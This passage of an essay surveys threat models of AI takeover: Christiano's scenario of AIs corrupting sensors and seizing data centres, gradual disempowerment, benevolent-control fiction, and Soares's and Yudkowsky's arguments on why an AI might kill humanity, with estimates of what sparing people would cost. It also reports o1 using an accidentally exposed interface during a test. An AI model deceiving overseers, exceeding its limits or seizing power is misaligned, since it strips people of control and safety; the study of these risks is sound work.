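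For a while people can still shut everything down, although any country that does so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Later they lose that option because they no longer know what they would be shutting down. Inspectors who take a factory apart can't tell whether it makes widgets or weapons without asking another AI. By this point people have lost control of events, and hardly anyone could say when it happened. Yet by every measure they have, most people are healthier, better educated and happier than before.

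Eventually the AIs corrupt the sensors and communications. They seize data centres and permanently replace the records used for training with perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who might intervene. Christiano writes that humans are now either dead or completely without power, but he doesn't say which.

The plot gives Christiano little basis for deciding whether the AIs would kill humans. The AIs want the reports to look good, and once they control the reports, living people can't affect how the reports look. The AIs then have no reason to kill people who can't interfere, or to feed them. Christiano also considers a variant in which the AIs have some other aim and need only prevent humans from reclaiming the resources the AIs control, which they could do with or without killing anyone.

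In the discussion, Christiano said that none of these AIs cared about humans getting what they want. Taken literally, that makes the AIs indifferent to people, and people who depend on them for food and electricity are in great danger as soon as the AIs want the land or the power for something else. Christiano leaves both endings open, but his description of the AIs fits the deadlier one better. He didn't present the story as his central forecast. He expected aligning AI to be easier than it is in the story, society to cope less well, and the outcome to be better.

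### Why this isn't enslavement

Barnett's harsher future, in which AIs keep people poor and oppressed, resembles slavery or colonial rule. Human conquerors exploited the people they defeated because they wanted their labour. An AI would have the same motive only if human labour were useful to it.

Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" of ability in which an AI would have reason to put humans to work or suppress them. An AI below the zone is too weak to control people, and one above it gains nothing by doing so, since it can do all the work better itself and they pose no threat to it. Sable is inside the zone during its pandemic, when it still needs human workers, and leaves it once it has molecular factories. Bales notes that the zone might not exist, because any AI strong enough to control humanity might also be strong enough to do without it. An AI could also stay in the zone for longer if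 it was good at seizing power but bad at other tasks, such as physical repairs.

Even inside the zone, force may not be the best way to get people to work. Paying them avoids the risk that they will fight back, perhaps with the help of other AIs. People employed by an AI might live quite well, though an AI that wanted as much work from them as possible would leave them less room for lives of their own.

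Enslavement is therefore more plausible as a phase of a takeover than as its ending. The one exception is an AI whose aim is about people themselves, such as having humans express approval. It would have a use for humans other than labour, however capable it became. The creatures at the end of *AI 2027* serve such an aim. If Consensus-1 had used real people instead, they might have lived under its control forever, in whatever condition produced the most approval.

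### Nesov's argument for survival in good conditions

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov argues that if an AI keeps humans alive, it will probably treat them well. He considers this the most likely result of the current course of AI development.

Nesov begins with how humans mistreat animals. Factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of people extracting something valuable from them. Species die out when preserving them is expensive or awkward, since people would have to notice the problem, coordinate, and put up with any damage the animals do. Nesov argues that a technologically mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, so they wouldn't suffer from being exploited. It would also be competent enough to notice the problem and coordinate, and once its advantage was overwhelming, humans couldn't harm it. He imagines that humans might have no direct access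 to the physical world, so the AI wouldn't need to tamper with their minds to make them safe neighbours.

Nesov then asks what it would take to give the surviving humans good lives. Medicine, housing, education and protection all require knowledge and organisation, and a superintelligence has plenty of both. But its supply of matter is limited, because the speed of light and the expansion of the universe restrict how much anyone can ever reach. Most of what the AI gives up for humanity is therefore the matter it sets aside. Running that share as well as possible takes only a fraction more, so Nesov sees no reason for the AI to run it badly.

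Humans would then be short of only one thing, matter. Nesov estimates that about four billion galaxies are within reach. A billionth of them would be four galaxies, so people could be vastly richer than anyone alive today and still have lost almost everything they might have had. Their share of matter would also limit how much computation they could run, so no human mind could ever grow to match the AIs in charge. In the very distant future, as stars burn out and matter decays, a small share would run out sooner than a large one, which would limit how long people and their civilisations could last.

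Nesov's reasoning is strongest against the scenario in which an AI keeps people alive in squalor to save resources, and weaker if the AI keeps them for reasons of its own. One reader remarked that "we don't get to choose what existence means", and suggested that it might amount to storage space for a brain scan. Nesov answered that he was describing what happens within the resources an AI has already granted to humanity's future, whatever its reason. But the reason matters, because an AI that wanted humans as a historical exhibit might prefer to keep them as they were in 2025, illnesses included, and could do so just as efficiently.

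He expects most of the danger to come earlier, before any AI has an overwhelming advantage. The first AGIs might fear superintelligence for the same reason humans do, because they wouldn't know how to make one that shared their values. If enough of them had influence, they might pause its development, perhaps for decades. They could come into conflict with humans during that time, but the pause would also make it more likely that the superintelligence they built inherited their values, including any regard for people. A reader thought such a pause unlikely. Some humans would resist replacing their current values with a smarter being's, but the reader saw no reason to expect that of AIs, and predicted that any real AGI would want to speed up the development of superintelligence.

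### How delicate the balance is

The same reader objected that comfortable disempowerment rests on "a very fragile equilibrium", because it would require the AIs to value humans within a narrow range. If they valued humans even slightly less than the other things they could do with the same resources, humans would die out, quickly or slowly. If they valued humans slightly more, human preferences would start to carry weight, and the AIs would be sharing power.

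Nesov came closest to answering this in replies to other people. He granted that his argument needs AIs at least minimally aligned with human interests, and that it "only helps up to a point" that keeping people alive would take few resources. He therefore accepted that less aligned AIs would be dangerous, but he did not establish how wide the range of alignment is in which humans survive without power.

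How wide a range of AI values leads to permanent disempowerment depends on the way the AI values people. Suppose an AI gets value *a* from each unit of resources that humans use and value *b* from each unit it spends on its other aims. It gives humans everything if *a* is even slightly above *b*, and nothing if *a* is slightly below. For an AI like this, permanent disempowerment would be an extraordinary coincidence.

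Now suppose that the AI puts a fixed value *V* on humanity continuing to exist in good condition, that this takes an amount *h* of resources, and that the AI sees no point in giving humans more. It keeps humans alive whenever *V* is greater than *b* × *h*, the value it would get from using those resources for something else. Because *h* is a small part of what the AI controls, *V* can be small compared with everything else it cares about. Humans still receive only *h* however far *V* rises above that threshold, so the AI would leave them alive and powerless across a very wide range of values for *V*.

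Nesov evidently has the second sort in mind. He makes a comparison with how humans would probably feel about an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses. They wouldn't want it to die out or suffer if preventing that was safe and took almost no resources. People who felt that way would leave the octopuses an ocean, but few would offer them the galaxy.

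## Endings in which humans are comfortable and irrelevant

To be comfortable as well as alive, irrelevant humans would need something to keep them healthy, safe and well supplied. People might leave Nesov's octopuses an ocean but do nothing more for them, and the octopuses would go on dying of parasites and shark bites.

A future in which humans are comfortable but irrelevant still isn't a good one, because they can't change its course. If everyone alive came to dislike the direction the world was taking, that would sooner or later make a difference in a society that humans controlled. Here, people might get better entertainment, but the factories, armies and spacecraft would carry on as before. People might not notice the shift from one society to the other, because living standards could be the same in both.

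### Machines that guard people from harm

Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947) is a classic early version of this ending. Its hero, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in a small town. One afternoon he finds a new shop run entirely by small black robots. They call themselves humanoids and follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". The next morning one of them asks him to sign over his business in exchange for their service. When he refuses, it tells him that human enterprise is no longer necessary.

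The humanoids win the town without force, by offering every household a free trial. One of Underhill's salesmen quits because his new humanoid has told him he needn't work any more. A customer wants her money back, and the bank refuses Underhill further credit after the humanoids make a large deposit. By the end of the day the humanoids are helping the police. One stops Underhill for driving through cross traffic and explains that driving is too dangerous for humans and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver.

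To protect people, the humanoids then watch everything they do, prevent suicide, and operate on the brains of those who resist. The Kirkus Reviews notice of *The Humanoids*, a volume that pairs the story with its sequel, describes a rule so implacable that people may do nothing dangerous, exciting or new. Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids after a war destroyed his planet. He wanted machines that would help people and that no human could exploit, and as a result even he can't stop them. After he and Underhill try, the humanoids operate on him, and he wakes with no memory of his past and says he is happy. Underhill goes home and sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

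Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, reads the story as an answer to Isaac Asimov, whose Three Laws of Robotics had appeared five years earlier. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. The second tells robots to obey people unless that conflicts with the first. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* notes that Williamson's directive makes the same basic points. The inaction clause causes the trouble. Almost everything people do carries some risk, so a robot that must prevent all harm has a reason to forbid almost everything. Ordering it to stop won't help, because obedience ranks below protection. Williamson's directive mentions obedience first and doesn't say which duty takes priority, but the humanoids also rank protection above obedience. They are misaligned because Sledge gave them the wrong objective,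 and they carry it out faithfully.

Williamson said in a 1991 interview that he had only later realised where the story's feeling came from. He spent his first years on a remote ranch in Mexico, where his mother was so frightened of the surroundings that she kept him in a crib for too long. He felt trapped by people he couldn't hate because he loved them. Underhill is in a similar position, since the humanoids are never cruel to him and wouldn't recognise any complaint he has as legitimate.

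Sledge's brain surgery is harder to classify, but it plausibly counts as death under Greenblatt's definitions. If the humanoids operated on everyone, the ending would then be extinction, even though everyone would be in excellent physical health. An ending therefore counts as comfortable irrelevance only if people keep their own minds, and in Williamson's story only those who give in, as Underhill does, keep theirs.

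### An AI that satisfies everyone's values

Underhill is safe and well fed, but he wants to run his business, drive his car and mend his own kitchen door. The AI in *Friendship Is Optimal*, a 2012 story by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, would take all of those wishes seriously.

In the summary on TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game based on *My Little Pony*. Hanna, who runs the studio and is a leading expert on AI, builds Celest-AI, an AI version of the ponies' ruler, Princess Celestia, and gives it a single drive, to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". Celest-AI needs people's consent to upload them into the game, where those who agree live as ponies among friends it has made to suit them. These friends are full persons with minds of their own. Outside the game, civilisation slowly collapses as people leave, and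 Celest-AI goes on to harvest the matter of other planets, some of which have intelligent inhabitants.

Some readers understandably take this for a utopia. Anyone who values hard work or danger can have it, so the usual complaint that paradise would be too comfortable doesn't apply. TV Tropes notes that some readers had to be told the story was meant as cosmic horror, not wish-fulfilment. A post in *Friendship is Optimal*, a discussion on the forum for the Eldraeverse science-fiction setting, makes a more careful case for the ending. Most humans in the story continue as minds recognizably descended from their earlier selves and have their values satisfied. The post calls this absurdly lucky compared with what usually happens to people who tinker with such AIs, especially since others in the story are trying to build one too.

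That defence compares the story with other ways of losing control of an AI, and by that standard the outcome is very good. Readers who find it horrifying are presumably comparing it with a future in which people stay in charge. The two judgements are compatible, but both leave out the aliens.

The consent requirement protects people less than it seems to. TV Tropes observes that Celest-AI understands human psychology so well, and has so much influence over events, that it could get almost anyone to agree to an upload, however reluctant they were at first. It can follow its rule and still get nearly the same result as it would without one. People who refuse have to live in a collapsing society, which is itself a strong reason to agree. By Greenblatt's definitions, most of these people have probably survived, even though the AI helped bring about their consent.

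Some people want to affect what really happens to the world, and Celest-AI can't satisfy that value inside its game. It could give them real influence only by giving up some of its control. It could instead let them believe they were shaping history, or persuade them to want something else. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a related point in 1974 with his "experience machine", which would give its users any experience they liked. He thought people would refuse to plug in for life, partly because they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them. It's unclear how much real influence over the world matters to a typical person, since most people today have little of it and don't seem to miss it much.

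Iceman has since withdrawn the story as a forecast, arguing that language models work nothing like Celest-AI. They learn about human values from text and don't pursue a single programmed goal. This makes Iceman's route to the ending less likely, but an AI with a different history could still look after people in a world it controlled.

### Losing influence without a seizure of power

The humanoids and Celest-AI both set out to run people's lives. In the first half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano described how people could lose control of their society without any machine intending it. He began by noting that it is easier to train a system to improve what can be measured than what people actually want. A system can more easily learn to raise reported life satisfaction than to help people live well, to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and to increase people's wealth on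 paper than to increase their real control over resources.

Better machine learning widens this gap. For a while people can correct the measures they see going wrong, but only if they understand what the systems are doing. Eventually human reasoning can't compete with manipulation that trial and error keeps refining, and society pursues goals that nobody quite chose. Christiano imagined that many people would sense something was wrong and that attempts at reform would fail, with no single moment when control was lost.

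Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, put more weight on the fact that institutions need people. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
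3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike by workers nobody needs has no force.
4. These systems already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AIs may pursue the rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, because money buys political influence and politics can bring in more money.
6. In the end people can't command resources or influence outcomes, and they may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

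People have money to spend mainly because companies pay them for useful work, and their spending steers what companies produce. About 60% of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A company that keeps humans in charge of its decisions will be slower than one that doesn't, so competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI. Workers and firms will also stop investing in skills that AI is about to replace, which speeds up the replacement. The danger might not show up in people's pay until late. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from earlier economic simulations, wages rise while some tasks still require humans, then collapse before automation is complete.

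States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that this need helped bring about public education and wider political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less answerable to them. A government that lived on AI profits would be in a similar position, and it could also replace the soldiers and police who might have refused its orders. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can outlast some of the pressures that created them. But Norway still needs its people to work and pay taxes, so its example doesn't show what would happen in a state that didn't need its people at all.

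Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas have needed human minds to carry them, so beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear too. If AIs write, spread and consume most of what circulates, an idea can flourish without benefiting the people who hold it, or without any people holding it. Kulveit and colleagues give a small and mostly harmless example of machines helping to preserve and reproduce a personality. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat developed an erratic, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in later training data, and models from other companies could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

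The state could make up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues think this would move the problem from the economy to the state. People would depend on a government that no longer depended on them and that had gained new power over them.

The paper calls the milder outcome relative disempowerment, which closely matches comfortable irrelevance. People live well on investments or a basic income, crime is low, public services work, and elections continue. But almost all economic activity might serve AI operations that have nothing to do with humans, and politicians would rely on AIs to tell them what to legislate and even what the law is. The paper compares human culture in such a world to the cultures of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal.

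No individual AI has to be misaligned for this to happen, and each may do what its users ask. It is a takeover only in the sense that AIs collectively end up with the power, a result nobody intended. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose their influence. A war, a popular revolt or a slump caused by lost wages could interrupt that progress, but it would have to come early, while people still had enough leverage to use the interruption.

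### Whether the comfort would last

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch published a story about a "production web" that begins comfortably but ends in human extinction. Companies adopt AI tools to help their managers, and those that fully automate management do better than the rest. The automated companies in mining, construction, manufacturing and energy trade more and more with each other, until together they can operate without outside input. By the time people are sure that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the companies' facilities are everywhere, well defended, and supplying people's basic needs. The companies no longer have to please humans, so less of what they do benefits anyone. Over time they use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

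Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar slide from relative to "absolute" disempowerment. AIs could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable even as the economy grew fast. Producers might abandon supply chains that served only humans. Entertainment and pleasant drugs could stay cheap because thinking would be cheap, so people might have plenty of entertainment but too little food.

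Mowshowitz admired the paper but thinks its conclusion is too mild and that humans probably wouldn't survive such a transition for long. He expects people who let AIs act independently to outcompete people who supervise them, so many AIs would soon have no real human owner. Humans would then have to pay for the land and energy they need to survive by doing work that AIs do better. A "gradual" transition could also take only a few years. David Dalrymple, a researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought in early 2025 that an irrecoverable loss of control might be one to five years away. He thought extinction would take longer, perhaps ten to twenty years, because robotics is difficult. On those guesses, the comfortable period might last a decade or so.

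Greenblatt doubts that people would lose control in this way if AIs were loyal to their users. He grants that humans might all lose their jobs. But shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their own power, and they could ask their AIs whether a proposed arrangement would take that power away. Unless the AIs deliberately gave bad advice, he argues, people would see the danger and act on it out of ordinary selfishness, even without cooperating.

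A defender of the paper answered him with a model of two competing teams of humans and AIs. The humans in team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Those in team B ask for the same thing but insist on staying in charge. The defender predicted that team A would survive but its humans would no longer be in power.

Greenblatt replied that keeping humans in charge needn't slow B down. B's AI could gather power exactly as A's did, while using a tiny fraction of the resources to keep the humans alive and letting them decide what to eventually do with the rest. If the teams started out equal and only one could win, B's chance of winning would be close to 50%.

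Greenblatt also roughly estimated B's chances if making AIs loyal is an unsolved problem. He assumed that B's head start is equally likely to be anything from minus three to plus three months, and that B stops for one month to work on making its AI loyal, which succeeds half the time. B has a 2/6 chance of starting more than a month ahead, which it needs to keep its lead, so its chance of winning with humans in control is 2/6 × 1/2, or one in six, a third of the earlier figure. But Greenblatt attributes the drop to misaligned AI and to A's indifference about keeping control, which he considers a different problem from the one in the paper.

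Their disagreement depends largely on whether human control causes a one-time loss of resources or permanently slows growth. If B loses a tenth of its resources at the start and then grows as fast as A, it will always have about 47% of the total. If it starts level but grows at 9% a year while A grows at 10%, its share falls to about 29% after a century and 1% after five centuries. Greenblatt expects a one-time loss. That seems right for human control over what resources are finally used for, since an AI could leave such decisions until the competition was over. Human involvement in daily decisions would slow growth permanently. So if AIs are loyal, the most likely result is that most people lose their influence while a small number keep theirs.

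That outcome could be very comfortable and very unjust, but humanity wouldn't be irrelevant, because some humans would still decide where civilisation was going. It might also be unstable. One participant in the discussion suggested that a country that spent heavily on supporting its citizens could lose ground to one that spent only on power, just as a firm with human employees loses to one without.

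Horses are the usual example of a species that lost its economic use. The writer John David Pressman says the American horse population peaked at about 26.5 million around 1920 and was 6.7 million in 2023, so it is still a quarter of its peak a century after cars and tractors replaced horses. A proportional fall in the US human population would return it to its 1906 level of about 85 million, which Pressman points out is far from extinction.

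Horses are still around because people enjoy riding, racing and keeping them, which makes the figures less comforting. If people had wanted horses only for transport and ploughing, the number might have fallen close to zero. Horses also have no say in their numbers. The comparison therefore supports human survival only if AIs, or whoever controls them, want humans for something other than work.

The human population could shrink without anyone killing or mistreating people. Pressman argues that birth rates decline because children no longer benefit their parents economically, and he points to South Korea's rate of about 0.72 children per woman as a preview. At that rate each generation is about a third as large as the one before, so ten generations would reduce eight billion people to fewer than 200,000. A well-kept population might dwindle away through its own choices, though a ruling AI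 that cared about human numbers could presumably intervene.

Human comfort seems more secure in Williamson's and Iceman's stories than in the gradual ones. The humanoids and Celest-AI exist to look after people, and by the end they have no serious rivals. In the production web, companies keep people comfortable only while it is useful to please them. For human comfort to last in a world that humans don't control, something has to value it for its own sake and be powerful enough to keep providing it despite competition.

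### Whether a comfortable ending is bad in itself

Suppose the comfort lasted, and the AI in charge was kind and sensible and left people's minds alone. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that this would still be a bad outcome, because people would be the AI's pets. He relied on an idea of freedom that Philip Pettit has defended, in which being free means not being at anyone else's mercy. A slave with a gentle master may never be beaten or even given an unwelcome order, but is still unfree because the master could change his mind at any time and nothing would stop him.

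Morgan Luck replied in *Freedom, AI, and God* (*AI & Society*, 2025) that domination by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad. Luck compares such an AI to an all-powerful God, who could interfere in anybody's life at any time without anyone being able to prevent it. If Pettit's kind of freedom is essential to a good life, the existence of such a God would be a disaster for everyone, however loving God was. Very few believers see it that way. They care whether God is good, and most would say that God's power makes their lives better. Someone who accepts this about God needs a reason to think differently about an equally benevolent AI.

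The comparison weakens one part of Sparrow's case. Slaves have to flatter their masters and watch their moods, which is a large part of what makes even mild slavery degrading. People under a reliably friendly AI wouldn't have to do either. They would still lack the standing of someone whose agreement is needed, and reasonable people differ over how much that standing is worth by itself.

The best reply in Pettit's defence is that God's goodness, as most believers understand it, can't fail, while an AI's goodness results from how people built it. Rendall and colleagues mention Luck's article alongside the suggestion that a superintelligence might adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and ideally rational. They object that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would converge on the same moral views, and that an AI which recognised the right values might still not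 act on them. Sledge would have called his humanoids friendly when he built them, and by their own standards they remained friendly. They show how a machine that is wrong about what is good for people could still see itself as kind. People could correct such a mistake if they were able to overrule the machine, but otherwise they would have to hope it made none.

This reply is much stronger against entrusting the world to an AI than against living under one that had proved itself over thousands of years. With a proven AI, the danger of a mistake would be small, and the remaining objections would concern people's standing and whatever larger future humanity had lost. But an AI friendly enough to take people's wishes seriously would know that many of them wanted a real say. It could give them one in at least some matters that affected the wider world, and to that extent they would no longer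 be irrelevant. If it controlled the whole reachable universe and still gave them no say, they would have some reason to doubt its friendliness.

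## Why an indifferent AI would kill people, and what sparing them would cost

Much of the dispute over extinction is about an indifferent AI, which might kill people while doing something else. But an AI could also kill people because doing so helped it take over, or because it wanted them dead or altered. In those cases, it matters much less that sparing them would take few resources.

### Three causes of death

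An AI might kill people to gain or keep power, as Sable does with its pandemic. Christiano, in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), thought this especially plausible for weaker AIs. They might carry out threats to make people back down, or be unable to make sure people were harmless without killing them. Failed takeover attempts can also kill people. Greenblatt points out in the Redwood Research essay that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely one of them will gain from something like a pandemic. He adds that precautions that only postpone a takeover could still prevent some of these deaths. But an AI might benefit from killing fewer people, for example if it still needs human allies.

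Indifferent AIs could also kill people by fighting each other. Christiano thought the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover was a conflict between powerful AIs in which each had to build fast, or seize what people need to survive, to beat the other.

The rapid growth of AI-run industry on Earth and then in space could kill people as a by-product. Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more. According to Ord (2021), *The Edges of Our Universe*, humanity controls about 12 trillion watts, or roughly a ten-thousandth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. If AIs doubled that figure every year by building fusion plants, after ten years their waste heat would equal about a tenth of the absorbed sunlight, enough by a simple radiation estimate to warm the surface by about 7°C.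 After fourteen years the average surface temperature would be close to the boiling point of water, and people would die well before then.

Finally, an AI might want something from people that would mean their death. Developers train AIs on human writing and human approval, so an AI could end up with strong preferences specifically about humans, like the AI in *AI 2027* that makes creatures to approve of what it does. Greenblatt expects this to add little to the death toll, because he thinks an AI that reflected on its aims would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people who happen to be alive. Christiano mentions simpler possibilities, such as an AI that doesn't like humans, or one that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

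An AI would give up little by sparing people mainly when the threat to them is its industrial expansion. Suppose that killing most of humanity would raise an AI's chance of winning from 98% to 98.1%. By not killing them, it would give up about a thousandth of everything it expects to achieve. Keeping people alive while its industry grows would probably require giving up less than a billionth. An AI willing to give up a millionth for human survival would therefore protect people from its factories but still kill them to improve its chance of winning. An AI that wants people dead would have to give up that goal to spare them, and having a bigger universe to use wouldn't make the sacrifice any smaller. Greenblatt concludes that a very small motive to keep people alive could prevent most deaths from industrial expansion, but only a large one would do much about the other causes.

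### Soares's argument

Soares was answering people who thought an AI might leave humanity alone because it had no particular reason to go out of its way to kill anyone. His argument has six premises:

1. The AI gives no weight to people or to any other sentient life, and it can achieve its aims better with more resources.
2. Living things contain more energy than it takes to extract it.
3. The sun offers far more energy, but the AI doesn't have to choose between the sun and the biosphere. It can take both.
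4. If the AI encloses the sun in collectors or takes it apart, life on Earth ends even if no machine ever touches it.
5. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and the new one might be a real threat.
6. Killing people is easier than making everything the AI owns safe against whatever they build next.

Soares thinks an indifferent AI would kill people for their energy, and that even if it had no use for that energy, the threat of a rival would be reason enough.

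The arguments about energy assume that the AI's aims are open-ended, since an AI that wanted only a few gigawatts could take them and stop. Yudkowsky (2024) replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that developers would keep building AIs. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would call that a failure and build another.

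He also expects training on hard problems to produce AIs that don't give up. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, which the company tested in 2024 by asking it to break into a program and retrieve secret text. The program had failed to start, so the model searched the network, found a control interface that the testers had exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command to print the text. This is good evidence of persistence, but not of a drive to acquire resources without limit, since the model had no further use for computers once it had the text.

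Yudkowsky's more technical argument is stronger. If training gives an AI a jumble of a hundred aims, and the AI could always serve even one of them slightly better with a little more energy, it has a reason to enclose the whole sun. The same reasoning can give some hope to people who think those aims might include slight care for humans. Some AIs might also dislike change and prefer not to expand. But Greenblatt notes that if several AIs hold power and even one wants rapid growth, that growth will happen unless the others fight that AI or agree on limits with it.

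An AI that could already collect the sun's output would have little reason to burn living things for energy. Soares, quoting a figure from memory, says that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. Even if that held for the whole planet, the sun would take less than a thousandth of a second to give off as much energy as all life on Earth contains. The biosphere would be worth burning mainly at the start, before the AI had many collectors in space. Soares suggests that the extra energy could speed up the AI's thinking or engineering, so that its probes set out sooner and reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of reach.

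One reader objected that taking people apart for their atoms assumes a kind of nanotechnology that may never work. Enclosing the sun does not require such speculative technology. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a swarm of separate mirrors in orbit, made mostly from Mercury's iron and silicates. Robots begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine material and launch it. Each batch takes five years to become working collectors, which power further mining. On these assumptions, the robots dismantle Mercury in 31 years and do most of the work in the last four.

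A complete swarm of solar collectors at Mercury's distance from the sun would block Earth's sunlight, and harvests would fail. Soares writes that the biosphere would freeze, but this isn't certain. Collectors that used the energy on the spot would give it off again as infrared radiation, and some of that would warm Earth, though plants can't grow in infrared light.

Other readers asked whether Soares was wrong to write of "the AI", as though only one would be in charge. If there were several, they might compete, and people might play them off against each other. One reply was that the AIs could divide the universe among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another participant compared them to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly while they conquered everyone else.

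### Guarding people instead of killing them

In a footnote, Soares argues that taking people apart sounds much easier than monitoring them closely enough to stop them from building a competing superintelligence while they do their best to evade detection.

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, and that running them would take little energy compared with what people's own bodies use. The guards could also care for people and manage the machinery of the place where they lived. They would be copies of systems the AIs already used everywhere else.

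A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so five guards as efficient as a brain would use about 100 watts, the same as one human body. Nobody knows how much power a superintelligence would need, but if each guard needed ten thousand times as much as a brain, forty billion of them, or five for each person, would still use only about two parts in a hundred billion of the sun's output.

Christiano estimated more broadly that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources on security and have much less than a one in a billion chance of serious trouble from humans. On those figures, the expected loss from the remaining risk might be larger than the resources used for security, because a one in a billion chance of losing everything is as bad, on average, as losing a billionth for certain. But serious trouble falls well short of losing everything, and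 people without their own chip factories or power stations would struggle to cause any.

Shulman's reply gives no reason to expect a strictly indifferent AI to spare people, because such an AI wouldn't spend even a tiny amount of resources on guards. The reply matters if an AI has some reason to keep people alive, because it wouldn't have to kill them for its own safety.

### The energy people need

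To find what fraction of the sun's light reaches Earth, divide the area of Earth's disc by the area of a sphere around the sun at Earth's distance. Earth's radius *r* is about 6.4 million metres, and its distance from the sun *d* is about 150 billion metres:

π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and Earth receives a little under half a billionth of that, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts.

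People themselves need far less. Yudkowsky estimates that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts. This is about five millionths of the sunlight reaching Earth, and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the sun's output. The figure is a bare minimum because it includes only the energy in people's food. Crops store roughly 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, so ordinary farming would need at least a hundred times as much energy, which is still less than a trillionth of the sun's output.

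The sun is a tiny part of what an AI could gain. Ord estimates that the part of the universe people could still affect contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. An AI that expected to reach even a small fraction of them could give up all the sunlight that falls on Earth and lose a negligible share of its resources. It would lose much more if looking after people delayed its expansion.

### The cost of delay

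The expansion of space is accelerating, so every year some distant galaxies pass permanently out of reach. Ord calculates that a signal sent today at the speed of light could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light years. This limit shrinks by about one light year each year. A sphere's volume shrinks proportionally three times as fast as its radius, so the yearly loss is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, and puts it at about three galaxies a year out of some 20 billion. A month's delay would lose one part in sixty billion.

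| What the AI gives up | Amount | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food energy for eight billion people | 8 × 10¹¹ watts | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the sun's output |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sun's output |
| A day's delay | about a hundredth of a galaxy | 5 × 10⁻¹³ of reachable galaxies |
| A month's delay | about a quarter of a galaxy | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of reachable galaxies |
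| A year's delay | about three galaxies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of reachable galaxies |

Probes slower than light would reach fewer galaxies, but Ord finds that the proportion lost to delay stays much the same. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched at 99% of the speed of light could reach 4.13 billion bright galaxies. On that count, a year's delay would lose a little less than one galaxy. All these figures assume that the expansion of space keeps accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. Ord warns that his limits might not hold if that model is wrong.

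The length of the delay is harder to estimate. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably slow an industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Christiano also guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, though he said the exact answer would depend on details of how AI-run industry grows. He estimated that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing people. On Ord's figures, an AI would lose a trillionth of its resources by waiting about two days and a billionth by waiting five years, so delays of a month or a year fall well within Christiano's range.

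Christiano also said that people who share Soares's and Yudkowsky's general outlook should expect sparing humans to delay an AI by hours or days, since they expect its technology to advance extremely fast. So although they are the most confident that everyone will die, their own assumptions imply that an AI would give up especially little by sparing people.

A month's delay would lose the AI only a trivial share of its potential resources, but that share amounts to more than fifteen billion stars, or about two for every person alive. An AI willing to devote a fixed share of its resources to people, such as a billionth, could easily accept this loss. One that put a fixed value on humanity might not, so it matters whether an AI's care for people grows with its resources.

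### Earth, shelters and uploads

An AI could keep people alive without keeping Earth habitable. Greenblatt ranks the options by the resources they would take. Preserving Earth would take the most, because the AI would have to hold back heavy industry or move it into space before it did catastrophic damage. Keeping people in shelters while machines boiled the oceans would take less, and uploading their minds would take less still. He thinks that even preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, while uploads might take around a trillionth or less.

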